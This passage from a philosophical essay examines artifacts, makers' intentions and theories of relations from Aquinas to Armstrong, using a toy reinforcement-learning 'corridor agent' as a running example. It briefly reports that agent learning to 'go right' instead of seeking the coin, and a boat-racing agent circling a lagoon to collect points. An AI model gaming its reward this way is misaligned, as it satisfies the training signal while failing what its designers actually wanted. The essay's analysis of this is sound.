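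The designers also lack the kind of idea a builder has of the finished product. A builder can draw every wall, but nobody who trains a large network pictures its parameters. In the corridor example, the designers need not have thought about *b*, the agent's tendency to move right regardless of where the coin is, or *w*, the weight it gives to the coin's direction.

But no maker's idea is complete. The contemporary philosopher Risto Hilpinen distinguishes an object's intended character from its actual character. The actual character is always much richer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The object fits its author's intentions if its actual character includes the intended one. A carpenter who wants an oak table for six people may have no view about the grain, and the table can still be just what she wanted.

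The grain, however, doesn't affect how many people can sit at the table, whereas *b* and *w* determine whether the agent reaches a coin that has moved, so the designers left open something that mattered to their purpose. Whether their idea can still serve as a measure of the result depends on how general it was, because even a general idea measures only the features it covers. If they wanted an agent that reaches the coin wherever it lies, then an agent with *b* = 4 and *w* = 0 already falls short of their idea during training, before any output reveals the problem. If they thought only about a coin in cell 5, that agent conforms to their idea as well as one with *b* = 0 and *w* = 4.

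Treating training as an instrument raises another difficulty. In the corridor, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the part of the designers' idea that separates them has no influence on the agent. If a mind measures only what it causes, the designers' idea seems unable to measure a feature that it did not cause. Aquinas has to say that it can. When workmen put a wall in the wrong place, the builder's plan did not cause the wall to be there, yet this is the sort of case in which he calls an artifact false. If ideas measured only the features they had produced, no product could be defective. The per se relation must therefore hold between the maker's mind and the product as a whole, so that the idea can measure even the features it did not cause.

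The training signal sometimes conflicts with what the designers want, as it did when the boat-racing agent circled a lagoon to collect points. An architect makes a comparable mistake if she writes 8 metres on a drawing when she means 9. If the builders follow the drawing, the wall will match it but not her idea. On Aquinas's account the idea is the measure, because neither a drawing nor a score is an intellect. The boat's developers also intended the agent to score highly, but as a means to finishing the race, so the agent achieved the means they intended without the end. Both intentions were theirs, so both relations are per se, and reporting only one would be misleading.

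### When the designers disagree

Suppose two people design the corridor agent together. One wants it to reach the coin. The other wants it to reach cell 5, to check that the simulation can handle a walk to the end. The coin is in cell 5 throughout training, and neither designer notices that they want different things. In the test, the output matches one wish and not the other. This isn't a contradiction, just as Socrates can be shorter than Simmias and taller than someone else. The agent depends on both designers, so it has a per se relation to each of their minds. But "the designers' objective" doesn't refer to any single thing, so the question of whether the output matches it has no answer.

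The designers might have prevented this conflict by giving one of them authority over the other, as an architect's plan normally overrides the mason's preferences on a building site. Or they could have agreed on a written specification. Aquinas says in *Question Three* that a form outside the artist also counts as his plan if he imitates it when he makes the thing, so a document could be their common measure. If they did neither, anyone who later declares the test a failure "by the designers' standard" has chosen one designer's wish over the other's. That choice supplies part of the standard, but it doesn't determine whether the output meets it.

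Dependence also helps to determine whose wishes count. A third colleague may have hoped that the agent would go left, but if nobody acted on her hope, the agent would have been the same without it, and she is in the same position as the reviewer. Language models are a less clear case because their developers often train them on many people's ratings of sample answers. These raters influence what the model becomes, unlike people who rate it after its release. But someone who compares two answers need not have any idea of the model as a whole, so by Aquinas's definition of an idea, the raters look more like the developers' instruments than like makers in their own right.

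### Intentions in recent accounts of artifacts

Many recent philosophers accept a version of this view without its theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, the standard definition of an artifact is an object made intentionally for a purpose, and some philosophers extend this to software. In Hilpinen's 1992 version, an artifact's existence and some of its properties depend on its author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. The encyclopedia identifies the author's work as the causal tie between the intention and the object, and the author succeeds to the degree that the object's actual character fits the intended one. Amie Thomasson went further. *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, which opposes her view, quotes her as requiring that someone, at least the maker, have a substantive concept of the kind of thing in question, and that the thing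 largely fulfil it.

These accounts use the maker's intention to settle what kind of thing an artifact is, as well as how good it is, and this makes failure harder to describe. Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, summarises the common position as the claim that something is a chair, for example, only if it is the successful product of someone's intention to make a chair. On this view, a carpenter who fails badly enough has not made even a bad chair. If the corridor designers intended to make a coin-seeker, it seems to follow that they never made one, and that the agent in the test is not a faulty coin-seeker. A defender can reply that the designers also intended to make a program that moves along a corridor. They succeeded in that, so the agent belongs to this broader kind and can still fail the more specific standard they had for it. Aquinas does not need this reply for moderate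 failures, since he allows that a craftsman can produce a "false work" that is still a work of his art.

Makers can also be mistaken about what they have made. Before the test, the designers wrongly believe that their agent heads for the coin. If their concept of the agent determined its nature, moving the coin could not have taught them anything about it. Thomasson's requirement that the thing *largely* fulfil the concept allows some errors, but in machine learning the designers may be wrong about the feature they cared about most. It is safer to say that the maker's idea determines what the agent is supposed to do, and to find out what it actually does by investigation. Aquinas treats the builder who has to count the rooms in the same way.

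The standard definition also excludes unintended by-products such as sawdust. The corridor agent's lean to the right looks like a by-product, since nobody wanted it for its own sake, but it brought the agent to the coin throughout training. Critics of the definition give a similar example of a path worn between a kitchen and a vegetable garden just by people walking there. An identical path made on purpose would be an artifact, and the critics doubt that the distinction is worth drawing. The distinction matters if we want to know whether a path is *as it should be*, because an unplanned path can't depart from a plan. Some philosophers, however, think that a history of selection can give things functions without a planner.

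Juvshik's main objection is that other people's attitudes matter as well as the maker's. Marcel Scheele gives two examples of how users can change what a thing is for. The Pieterskerk, a Gothic church in Leiden, became an event hall through a transfer of ownership and new contracts, with little physical change beyond the removal of the pews. Manufacturers designed the climbers' figure-eight to control a climber's own descent on a rope, but climbers widely adopted it to protect a partner too, and Scheele concludes that it really became a device for both. Juvshik proposes that an artifact can depend on its maker's intention or on a group's acceptance, and that it often depends on both. He thinks acceptance can be enough even where the maker's intention failed.

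If this is right, the line between the maker's mind and everyone else's is less sharp than Aquinas suggests. His criterion of dependence still fits the examples if we apply it to a thing under a description. The Pieterskerk's walls depend on its builders, but its being an event hall depends on the people who converted it and now treat it as one, so as an event hall it has a per se relation to *their* ideas. Similarly, if engineers adopted the corridor agent as a tool for checking that the right-hand end of a corridor is reachable, its new role would depend on their standard, and by that standard its arrival in cell 5 without the coin would be a success. The reviewer who merely hopes for odd-numbered cells has given the agent no new role, so her hope remains incidental to it.

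## Whether a relation is anything besides the things related

A follower of Aquinas can call the corridor agent's match with its designers' wish a real relation in the agent, but this leaves open what the match is. The agent has its parameters and position, and the designers have their wish, but it isn't obvious that the world also contains a match. Some medieval philosophers held that a relation is a further feature of each related thing. Others held that only the things and their ordinary features exist, or that a relation exists only in the thought of someone who compares them. Most of these philosophers started from the same premise, that a single property cannot belong to two things at once.

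### Why a property could not have two subjects

Most medieval writers denied that any single property holding between two things exists outside the mind. They did know the modern idea of such a relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared it to a road between two cities or a palisade between two watchtowers.

Their main reason came from Aristotle, who divided everything into substances, such as a man or a stone, and accidents, such as a man's height or colour, which exist *in* a substance as their subject. Being taller is not a substance, so if it exists outside the mind, it must be an accident. Each accident has only one subject. If Simmias and Socrates are both pale, for example, there are two palenesses, and Simmias can lose his in the sun while Socrates keeps his. Aquinas concluded that a single relation cannot be in two subjects, because no accident can.

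So most of them kept Aristotle's pair of relations, one in the father and one in the son. Albert the Great considered an objection, which Brower quotes in *Relations Without Polyadic Properties*. The road from Thebes to Athens is also the road from Athens to Thebes, so perhaps fatherhood and sonship are one relation described from different ends. Albert replied that the comparison fails because nothing stretches between a father and his son.

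Nicholas of Paris, a thirteenth-century master, took the other side. According to Brower's *Aristotelian vs. Contemporary Perspectives on Relations*, Nicholas thought that "fatherhood" and "sonship" are two names for one relation, which exists in the father and the son together "as in one subject", much as the number four exists in four men. This let him keep the rule that an accident has one subject, but only by counting two people as one subject. Brower admits that it is hard to know exactly what Nicholas meant.

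Historians disagree about how widely earlier writers shared the usual view. Marenbon (2018), in *Relations in Earlier Medieval Latin Philosophy*, challenges what he calls the "Standard Account", on which medieval philosophers before Ockham treated relations as real accidents, each in a single subject. He argues that this account does not fit most Latin discussions from Augustine (writing around 400) to the end of the twelfth century. If he is right, nobody can cite eight centuries of agreement in favour of such relations. His challenge covers the lifetime of Peter Abelard (d. 1142), but not the thirteenth- and fourteenth-century writers who supply most of the arguments below.

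### Auriol's interval and Albert's reply

Peter Auriol accepted that nothing outside the mind has two subjects, and he drew the most radical conclusion from it. Spelled out, his argument about intervals has four steps:

1. If a relation existed outside the mind, it would be a single thing between the two things it relates, like an interval.
2. Such an interval would need a subject to exist in.
3. Neither of the two things could be its subject, because it would lie between them, and nothing between them could be its subject either.
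4. So relations exist only in the mind's apprehension.

This position is called conceptualism about relations. Brower shows what it depends on by listing four claims that cannot all be true:

- Relations are what things are related by.
- What things are related by is a two-place property.
- No two-place property exists outside the mind.
- Things are related whatever any mind does.

Auriol rejected the claim that things are related independently of any mind. Nicholas of Paris kept it and accepted that two-place properties exist outside the mind. Most of the others held that one-place features, such as two men's heights, can relate two things without a two-place property.

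Albert defended this last answer a generation before Auriol, against a similar argument that he traced to the Islamic philosophers Avicenna and Alfarabi. (Brower thinks that Avicenna, at least, did not accept its conclusion.) In Brower's illustration, we can see the colours and feel the temperatures of hot black coffee and cold white cream, but we don't perceive their dissimilarity as a further thing. The objector infers that nothing outside the mind corresponds to the concept of dissimilarity, and that the mind must supply the dissimilarity when it compares the two liquids.

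Albert's reply, as Brower reconstructs it, depends on two meanings of "corresponds". Something might correspond to a concept by having the same structure. Nothing outside the mind corresponds to "dissimilar" in this sense, because the concept has two places and each colour or temperature has only one. But something might also correspond to a concept by making the concept correct to apply, as the colours and temperatures do. So the lack of a two-place thing outside the mind does not show that the mind supplies the dissimilarity. Brower compares this to John Locke's view of colour, on which nothing in a strawberry resembles our idea of red, but its surface still makes it correct to call the strawberry red.

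The same reply works for the agent. "Matches" has two places, one for the agent's position and one for the designers' wish. We can deny that any third thing connects the position and the wish, and still hold that these two make it correct to say that they match.

Another problem for Auriol is that his view makes certain facts depend on us. Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio II/D1/Q5*, part of his revised Oxford lectures, had already attacked the idea that a relation exists only when an intellect compares things. He thought this idea would destroy the unity of the universe, which, like an army's, consists in the order of its parts. Nothing could be made of parts, since parts have to be united to make a whole. Causes could not act, since a fire, for example, has to be near a pot to heat it. And mathematics would no longer be about anything real, since it proves relations, such as the equality of a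 triangle's angles to two right angles.

In the argument about parts, Scotus said that nothing real depends on a mere product of thought, except perhaps a work of art. The corridor agent is a work of art in this sense, but the exception doesn't necessarily support Auriol. Scotus may have been thinking of the maker's plan, and a maker can plan a thing without comparing it with anything.

His examples are good evidence that things are related independently of our minds, but they do not show that a relation is a further thing in the world. Ockham denied that it is, and he used nearly the same examples to argue against conceptualism.

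### Whether the heights are enough

Among philosophers who agreed that one-place features relate things, reductive realists took these features to be ordinary ones. Abelard held that the only thing in Simmias that makes him taller than Socrates is his height, and he took this to be Aristotle's view. He suggested that a man's height relates him to other men just as being red, juicy and sweet makes an apple good.

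According to non-reductive realism, each man has an accident in addition to his height. Albert called it a "looking out" toward another thing. Unlike his height, which is not directed at anyone, Simmias's being taller is directed at Socrates. Albert conceded that it is difficult to say more about such accidents because they are unlike substance, quantity and quality.

Scotus gave the best-known argument for the non-reductive view:

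1. Nothing is really the same as something that it can exist without.
2. A white thing can exist without being like another white thing, as it would if it were the only one.
3. So its likeness to another white thing is not really the same as its whiteness.

He defended the first premise by saying that without it we could not prove any two things distinct. For example, we can show that Socrates is not a stone by pointing out that he can exist when the stone does not. He also noticed that one whiteness can support many likenesses, one to each other white thing, and that being whiter does not in itself make a thing more like the others. He thought that if likeness were just whiteness, each white thing should have only one likeness, and a whiter thing should have more of it.

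The reductive realist can accept the first premise and question how Scotus uses the second. When the other white thing perishes, the one that remains is no longer like it, but it does not follow that the remaining thing has lost an ingredient called likeness. A biscuit becomes the last in the tin when someone eats the others, and few people would think that it has gained a new ingredient. The word "like" refers to the whiteness of one thing and indirectly refers to, or *connotes*, the whiteness of another. It stops applying when the second whiteness goes, although the first remains. This also explains how there can be many likenesses with only one whiteness, since the word can connote many other things.

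Scotus had a harder case. Suppose two parts make up a whole, and their union is nothing apart from the parts. If we separate the parts, both still exist, so their union should still exist, which is absurd. Similarly, if a fire's nearness to a pot were nothing but the fire and the pot, they would be near each other even when they were far apart. In both cases the things still exist, with the same colour and height, so the reductive realist has to count a thing's location among its ordinary features. This is easy in the corridor if the program stores one number for the agent's cell and another for the coin's, because the agent and the coin are in the same cell whenever the numbers are equal. It is less clear that a brick has a location apart from its distances to other things.

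Opponents also argued that the non-reductive view leads to an infinite regress. If likeness is a different thing from whiteness, then its difference from whiteness is another relation, which must itself be different from likeness, and so on forever. Scotus stopped the regress with his own premise about which things can exist without others. A likeness cannot exist without its foundation, so its relation to that foundation is not a further thing. He used the same reasoning to conclude that a creature's dependence on God is really the same as the creature, since no creature could exist without it. His reply is consistent, but he concedes that some things are related without a separate relation, which makes it harder to insist that two white things need one.

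### Parsimony and Harclay's change of view

Ockham argued that they do not need one. His reasoning has two premises:

1. We should not suppose that there are more things than we need to explain what is true.
2. If Socrates is white and Plato is white, that is enough to make it true that they are alike.

It follows that we should not posit a likeness in addition to the two whitenesses. He also pointed out that his view easily explains how Socrates can become shorter than Simmias without changing. If being shorter is nothing apart from the two heights, only Simmias has to grow.

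Non-reductive realists replied that parsimony cannot justify leaving out something real. Henry Harclay set out one of their arguments, which came from Avicenna and Aristotle. The being of a relation is to be toward something else, and the being of a height is not, so the two cannot be the same. This would also explain why we can say that a man is pale without mentioning anyone else, but have to say whom he is taller *than*. Ockham answered that the mind can express the same facts in different ways. We can say that Socrates is white and Plato is white, or that Socrates is like Plato in colour, and both statements describe the same two men.

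Albert cannot easily reject this answer, because he had insisted against the conceptualists that a concept need not have the structure of what makes it apply. If a two-place concept can apply because of one-place features, then a concept directed toward something else can presumably apply because of features that are not so directed. He would need another reason to think that this directedness belongs to the things themselves. Scotus's cases of union and nearness are a better reason, because they concern the world rather than our concepts of it.

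Harclay began as a firm supporter of Scotus's view and ended close to the one that Ockham later held. In between, he considered whether a likeness might be a pair of whitenesses, just as two things are enough to make the number two. He rejected this because of relations that run in one direction, such as fatherhood. If fatherhood were a pair of features, one in the father and one in the son, then part of the father's fatherhood would be in his son.

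On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Harclay concluded that Simmias's being taller is Simmias's height *in certain circumstances*, which include Socrates's being the height he is. If Simmias were alone in the world, he would have the same height but would not be taller than anyone. Harclay still said that a relation differs from its foundation, because a height considered by itself does not make anyone taller. His wording therefore sounds like Scotus's, although Harclay no longer believed in a separate relational accident.

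*Some Late Medieval Theories of the Category of Relation* (1984) distinguishes a further option, that two things are related because they exist in a certain real way. On this view a relation is a *mode*, or manner, of the related things rather than an additional thing. Scotus thought that this was largely a dispute about words. By calling a relation a thing, he meant only that it is something rather than nothing, and this would also be true of a mode that existed in things outside the mind and was distinct from its foundation. He was willing to add that a relation is a less perfect thing than a colour.

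### How Ockham could call relations concepts

Ockham agreed with Auriol that relations exist only in the mind, yet he also said that a white thing "really is similar, even though similarity is not really in this white thing".

The two statements are consistent if we distinguish the word "relation" from words such as "similar" and "taller". "Taller" applies to people, but Ockham treated "relation" as a term that applies only to concepts, somewhat as "noun" applies only to words. If nobody had ever spoken, there would have been no nouns, but there could still have been rivers. Similarly, the concept *taller than* is a relation and exists only in minds, but Simmias would be taller than Socrates even if nobody had ever formed that concept.

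Ockham generally separated being related from having a relation, which Aquinas had done only in special cases such as self-identity. Ockham even held that self-identity is as real as likeness, since both need only the things themselves and no mind. Giving up the idea that things are related *by* relations is mostly a decision about how to use a word. Calling the agent's match "only a concept" on Ockham's authority therefore leaves open whether the agent did what its designers wanted.

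Francisco Suárez, whose *Metaphysical Disputations* appeared in 1597, held that a relation is real but differs from its foundation only in thought. On his view, a white thing's likeness to another white thing is its whiteness, considered together with the other thing's existence. John Poinsot held that relation and foundation are distinct in reality. He also built on Aquinas's remark that a relation, unlike a quantity, is not by definition something outside the mind, because it is defined only as being *toward* something. The lexicon entry *Relation* describes this as the view that relation as such can exist either in reality or only in the mind. For example, if the designers stop wanting anything from the agent, we can still think of it as matching their old wish. On Poinsot's view, this is the same sort of relation as before, but it now exists only in our thought.

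### When the designers change their minds

Suppose the corridor program is idle one night, with *b* = 4 and *w* = 0. The designers want the agent to go to cell 5, where the coin always is. At two in the morning they decide they want it to go to cell 1 instead, but nobody touches the program. At one o'clock the system conformed to their objective, in the sense that it would very probably have done what they wanted if they had run it. At three o'clock it no longer conforms. The question is whether the system has changed.

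Duns Scotus's *Ordinatio I/D30/Q2* states the principle that nothing passes from one contradictory to the other without a change somewhere, since otherwise there would be no reason for a statement to be true at one time and false at another. In this case the designers have changed. Augustine had similarly noticed that a coin can gain or lose value solely because of people's states of mind. All the medieval parties could accept that the change in the designers made the difference, but they would disagree about whether anything also happened to the system, as they would about the metal of the coin.

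If conformity is a real relation in the system, Scotus's principles imply that the system did change. Its parameters still exist at three o'clock and the conformity does not, so the two were distinct and the system has lost the conformity. Scotus knew that people would object to this kind of change, and he borrowed a reply from Simplicius, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, who said that a thing which gains or loses a relation changes toward something else and not in itself. Aristotle had denied that there is motion in the category of relation, but Scotus pointed out that Aristotle also denied motion in the category of substance, yet allowed change there.

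This answer implies that a phone call between the designers can remove a real feature from a computer hundreds of miles away, without any signal reaching it. The system must also have a separate feature of this kind for every person whose wishes it fits, just as one thing's whiteness supports a separate likeness to each other white thing. Scotus's claim that relations have very little being of their own does not explain how the designers could destroy a real feature by talking to each other.

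Albert can say that the system did not change. He thought that if Socrates were alone in the world, he would already have the relational accident that would later make him shorter than Simmias, though it would not yet relate him to anyone. Similarly, the system could have an accident that makes it comparable with any wish about where the agent should go. At one o'clock this accident relates it to the designers' wish as conforming, and at three o'clock as failing to conform. This avoids action at a distance. However, the accident is the same at both times, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The parameters and the two wishes already explain that difference, and it is hard to see what the accident adds.

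Abelard and Ockham would also say that the system did not change, and they have no extra accident to account for. In Harclay's terms, the conformity was the parameters in the circumstance that the designers wanted cell 5. The parameters remain, but the designers no longer want cell 5. The drawback is that "the system conforms" is misleading. It looks like "the computer is warm", but it is also about the designers, and nobody could find the conformity by searching the computer. The same parameters were its conformity at one o'clock and are its failure to conform at three. This sounds contradictory until we mention the circumstances, as we have to do anyway when we say that the same man is both tall and short.

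Auriol also answers that the system did not change, but for a different reason. If nobody was comparing it with the objective at one o'clock, it had no conformity then to lose. This makes mistakes hard to explain. Suppose a colleague sleeps through the phone call, checks the parameters against the old objective at breakfast, and concludes that the system conforms to what the designers want. Auriol has to explain why she is wrong. The natural explanation is that these parameters take the agent to cell 5 and the designers now want cell 1. But both facts already held at three o'clock, when nobody was comparing anything. If they are enough to make her wrong at breakfast, they seem to be enough for the system to have failed to conform during the night. Auriol can refuse to call this a failure to conform until someone makes the comparison, but then he disagrees with Ockham mainly about what to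 call it.

The designers could restore the conformity by retraining the agent to go left, or by phoning each other again and returning to their old wish. Retraining would alter *b* or *w*, which anyone could detect by comparing the program with a copy saved at midnight. After another phone call, the two would still be identical. Scotus has to say that the system gained a real feature in both cases, whereas a reductive realist can say that only retraining changed it. The reductive view is better for this case because it requires nothing beyond the parameters and the wishes, and it still lets us say that the system stopped conforming at two o'clock, hours before anyone checked.

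## Whether the natures of the terms settle the relation

If Simmias is 180 centimetres tall and Socrates is 170, Simmias must be taller. But nothing about either man's body determines how far apart they stand. So the reductive realists' view, that things are related through their ordinary features alone, is easier to accept for some relations than for others. Philosophers now call a relation *internal* if the features of its terms settle whether it holds, and *external* if they do not. The distinction became central in the late nineteenth century, but the modern debate began earlier, with two philosophers who asked how much of a relation the mind contributes.

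### Locke and Leibniz

John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a relation arises when the mind sets one thing beside another and looks from the first to the second. We can think of Caius simply as a man, but to think of him as a husband we must also think of his wife. Locke concluded that relations are not part of a thing's real existence but come to it from outside. For example, Caius is a father today but stops being one if his son dies tomorrow, though nothing in Caius has changed.

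The example shows that a relation can end without a change in one of its terms, as medieval philosophers knew, but not that the mind ends it. Caius stops being a father when his son dies, even if nobody learns of the death for a month.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that some relations are ideal in his fifth letter to Samuel Clarke, a defender of Isaac Newton (The Newton Project publishes the 1717 English text). His example is the ratio between two lines, L and M, of which L is the longer. If we consider the ratio of L to M, L is the subject that has the relation, and if we consider the ratio of M to L, M is the subject. But we can also consider the ratio *between* them, without putting either first. Neither line alone can be the subject of this ratio. Nor can both together, because the ratio would then be an accident "with one Leg in one, and the other in the other". Leibniz inferred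 that this ratio lies outside both lines. Since it is neither a substance nor an accident, it must be "a mere Ideal Thing", though a useful one to consider.

His premise is the medieval one, that no accident has two subjects, but his conclusion is narrower than Auriol's. Only the ratio taken apart from both lines is ideal, and L's being longer is still an accident of L. He also did not think that ideal things are illusions. In the same letter he compared places in space to places in a family tree, which are ideal but "express real Truths". He told Clarke that motion depends on being observable, not on being observed, so L would still be longer than M if nobody were looking.

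In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke, Leibniz added that relations have a foundation in things but get their reality, as eternal truths do, from God's understanding. On this view, the corridor agent's midnight success would always have a mind to support it, namely God's. But God presumably understands that the outcome fits the designers' wish because it does fit. If so, the outcome and the wish are enough to establish the fit, and someone who does not believe in God can give the same account.

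### Bradley's regress

Some later philosophers held that all relations are internal, in the strong sense that a thing could not lack any of its relations and still be the thing it is. The encyclopedia article *Relations, Internal and External* traces their view mainly to G. W. F. Hegel's conviction that the world is completely rational. If some relations were external, there would be brute facts that not even God could deduce from universal truths.

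F. H. Bradley's *Appearance and Reality* (1893) contains the most famous argument against external relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) presents it as a dilemma. Suppose the relation R, *being two cells away from*, is meant to hold between the agent and the coin.

1. R is either nothing to the agent and the coin, or something to them.
2. If it is nothing to them, it cannot relate them.
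3. If it is something to them, R must itself be related to the agent and the coin, so there is a second relation, R′, that connects R with them.
4. R′ must in turn be something to R, the agent and the coin, which requires a third relation, R″.
5. The same reasoning applies to every relation we add, so we never arrive at one that does the connecting.

Bradley concluded that external relations are unintelligible because each would need a further relation to connect it to its terms, as if the glue between two boards needed more glue to hold it to them.

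David Armstrong replies that the fact that the agent is two cells from the coin cannot exist unless the two are so related, so once we accept the fact, we need no further link. Anna-Sofia Maurin and Peter Simons instead replace the general relation with a particular one that could not exist without relating this agent to this coin. Fraser MacBride objects that both replies rely on the assumption that things can be related, when Bradley's challenge was to explain how they could be. A fact, for example, differs from a list of its ingredients only because the ingredients are related.

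Bertrand Russell answered in 1924 that the sciences are full of spatial and temporal relations, and that a hidden error in Bradley's argument is more likely than such a serious error in science. This is a good reason to reject Bradley's conclusion, although it doesn't locate the error. The error is most likely in step 3, which treats R as one more object that needs attaching to the others. Several philosophers deny this and hold that when two things are related, their being related is not a further relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this would solve the problem, but adds that we would still need to explain why the opposite view is so tempting.

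### Why "L is greater than M" resists analysis

Russell's case for external relations depends on asymmetrical relations, which cannot hold in both directions. If L is longer than M, M is not longer than L. Many philosophers had assumed that every statement ultimately ascribes a predicate to a subject. Russell argued in *The Principles of Mathematics* that, on this assumption, a statement about two things must be analyzed either as two statements, each about one thing, or as a single statement about the whole they compose.

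Suppose L is 3 centimetres long and M is 2. To carry out the first kind of analysis, we need a predicate for each line, and together the two predicates have to convey that L is greater than M. There are several candidates:

- *"Greater."* This says too little, because M is probably greater than something too.
- *"Greater than M."* This says enough, but only because it mentions M. The relation we were trying to analyse is still there inside the predicate.
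- *"3 centimetres long" and "2 centimetres long."* Neither predicate mentions the other line. But they tell us which line is greater only because 3 centimetres is greater than 2, and that is another asymmetrical relation. If we try to analyse it in the same way, we need new predicates for the two lengths, and so on without end.
- *"Different in length from the other."* This is true of both lines, so it doesn't tell us which is the greater.

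The second kind of analysis also fails. On this analysis, the whole made up of L and M contains a difference of length. But this would be equally true if M were longer, since the whole would have the same parts and the same difference. To tell the cases apart, we have to go back to the parts and ask which is longer.

Russell inferred that some asymmetrical relations are ultimate, and that every asymmetrical relation contains at least one of these. He had once accepted the first kind of analysis and thought its contradictions inevitable. His conclusion matters for mathematics because number, order, space and time all involve relations of this kind.

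His argument shows only that we cannot state how the two lengths make L the greater without using an asymmetrical relation. The lengths can still make L the greater. If L is 3 centimetres long and M is 2, those lengths settle which is longer. So even when we cannot analyse a relation into separate features, those features can settle whether it holds.

According to Johansson's *All Relations Are Internal* (2011), Russell's papers of 1910–11 leave it uncertain whether he thought that all relations are external or only that some are. By 1924 he clearly meant only that some are.

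### Moore on the word "necessarily"

G. E. Moore found a mistake in the reasoning that makes it tempting to call every relation internal. If Simmias is taller than Socrates, then anyone who is not taller than Socrates must be someone other than Simmias. It can seem to follow that Simmias could not have existed without being taller than Socrates. In *External and Internal Relations* (1919), Moore pointed out that this inference moves the word "necessarily" from one place to another:

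- Necessarily, if Simmias is taller than Socrates, then anyone who is not taller than Socrates is not Simmias.
- If Simmias is taller than Socrates, then necessarily anyone who is not taller than Socrates is not Simmias.

The first has the form □(*p* → *q*), where the box means "necessarily", and the second has the form *p* → □*q*. The first is a truth of logic, since nobody can be both taller and not taller than Socrates. The second means that Simmias could not have stopped growing at 160 centimetres, which the first gives us no reason to believe.

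Moore thought that some relations are internal, but not all. A relation is internal in his sense if a thing that bears it to another could not have existed without doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible example. If you could not have had different biological parents, then your relation to them is internal. (It would be internal only on your side, because they could have existed without having you.)

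If every relation were internal in this sense, then when the agent misses the coin in the test, the designers could not truly say that the same wish might have been fulfilled. Yet when they decide to retrain the agent, they presumably believe that it might have been.

### The definition

Being taller is not internal in Moore's sense, because Simmias might have been short. But the two men's heights still settle it, and Armstrong's definition captures this. He calls a relation internal if the intrinsic features of its terms necessitate it. An intrinsic feature is one that a thing has in itself, without regard to how it stands to other things. So if *a* has the intrinsic feature F and *b* has the intrinsic feature G, the relation R between them is internal when

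□((*a* and *b* exist, *a* is F and *b* is G) → *a*R*b*).

If one man, *a*, is 180 centimetres tall and another, *b*, is 170, it follows that *a* is taller than *b*. But their intrinsic features never entail that *a* is three metres from *b*, since we could move one of them away without altering either man's body.

David Lewis noted that if we duplicate the electron and the proton of a hydrogen atom separately, the duplicates might be any distance apart, but if we duplicate the whole atom, we also duplicate the distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this makes distance an intrinsic feature of a larger thing depends on what the larger thing is. If it is only the electron and the proton taken together, its parts could have been further apart. If it is the electron and the proton *at a certain distance*, the external relation is already part of its description.

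Other philosophers think two classes are too few. Meinertsen (2011), in *Distinguishing Internal, External and Grounded Relations*, adds a third class of "grounded" relations, which he thinks Armstrong and others confused with external ones. He argues that only external relations are fundamental. Tugby (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Internal Relations*, instead divides the internal ones. He argues that some have their source in the essences of their terms, meaning what the terms fundamentally are, while others are grounded in other facts about the terms.

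### Whether internal relations add anything to what exists

Armstrong thought that internal relations are "no addition of being". John Heil and E. J. Lowe held similar views, and Simons says more bluntly that internal relations don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their reasoning with two Scottish mountains. Ben Vorlich is 3,094 feet high and Ben Vane is 3,002, so Ben Vorlich must be higher. If mountains with those heights exist, nothing more has to exist to make the comparison true. This is close to Ockham's argument that two white things need no further likeness to be alike.

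Perception is unlikely to decide the matter, because people disagree about what we perceive. Some opponents say that we can *see* that one thing is twice as large as another, and that we could not see a proportion that did not exist. But the objector whom Albert answered claimed that we never perceive the dissimilarity of coffee and cream as something in addition to the coffee and the cream.

MacBride has a better objection. He distinguishes what makes a statement true from what has to exist if it is true. Ben Vorlich is higher than Ben Vane because the two mountains have the heights they do. Their existence alone doesn't make the statement true, since both could have existed with Ben Vane the higher, but it couldn't be true if they didn't exist. So accepting a statement can commit us to things that don't make it true, and an internal relation might be one of them. Heil could answer that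 we should believe only in what makes statements true. But he would then need a new theory of how ordinary and formal sentences about things can be true, and it is unclear whether anyone can provide one.

A further objection returns to Russell's point about lengths. The two heights make Ben Vorlich the higher mountain only because 3,094 is greater than 3,002. Without this relation between the numbers, nothing explains why those heights have that result. Kevin Mulligan calls relations such as greater than, identity and resemblance "thin", in contrast to "thick" ones such as loving and killing. One can then hold that the heights remove the need for a thick relation between the mountains but not for a thin one between the heights. This seems the most reasonable position, because it keeps what is right in Armstrong's argument while accepting that the heights themselves are related.

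Physics raises a different worry, that there may be few intrinsic features for internal relations to rest on. Philosophers used to treat mass as a standard example of an intrinsic feature of a particle. But in relativity theory even a field has mass and energy, and it has them only in relation to the structure of spacetime. In quantum field theory, a particle's mass and charge depend on the scale at which one describes or probes the field. If nothing has any intrinsic features, then no relation is internal in Armstrong's sense, apart perhaps from a few that hold whatever the terms are like. That would undermine his proposal for reducing the number of things we must count as existing, but it would not make relations depend on an observer, since a feature such as a mountain's height may depend on the structure of spacetime without depending on anyone who measures it.

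Armstrong and MacBride disagree about what exists, but they agree that the mountains' heights settle which one is higher, and neither thinks that anyone has to compare them. For the corridor, this agreement matters more than the dispute.

### Match

In the successful run, the first term of the match should be the final state of the whole corridor, with the agent and the coin both in cell 5. The agent's position alone does not settle whether the designers got what they wanted, because the coin could have been in cell 1. The second term is the designers' wish that the agent end up where the coin is. Let F be the state's property of having the agent and the coin in the same cell, and let G be the wish's property of having that content about this corridor. Necessarily, if the final state has F and the wish has G, the state satisfies the wish.

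Matching therefore looks like an internal relation. The person who reads the log in the morning appears in neither F nor G, so her reading it cannot determine whether there is a match. Bradley's regress doesn't threaten this result, because we have not introduced the match as a third item that has to be attached to the state and the wish.

An external relation is involved, since the agent and the coin have to be in the same cell. Taking the whole corridor as one term only moves that relation inside the term, as with Lewis's hydrogen atom. But the agent and the coin can share a cell without an observer, just as an electron and a proton can be some distance apart without one.

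On Tugby's division, match is probably a relation that other facts ground. It is part of the nature of the designers' wish that a state with the agent at the coin would satisfy it, but not that such a state ever occurs.

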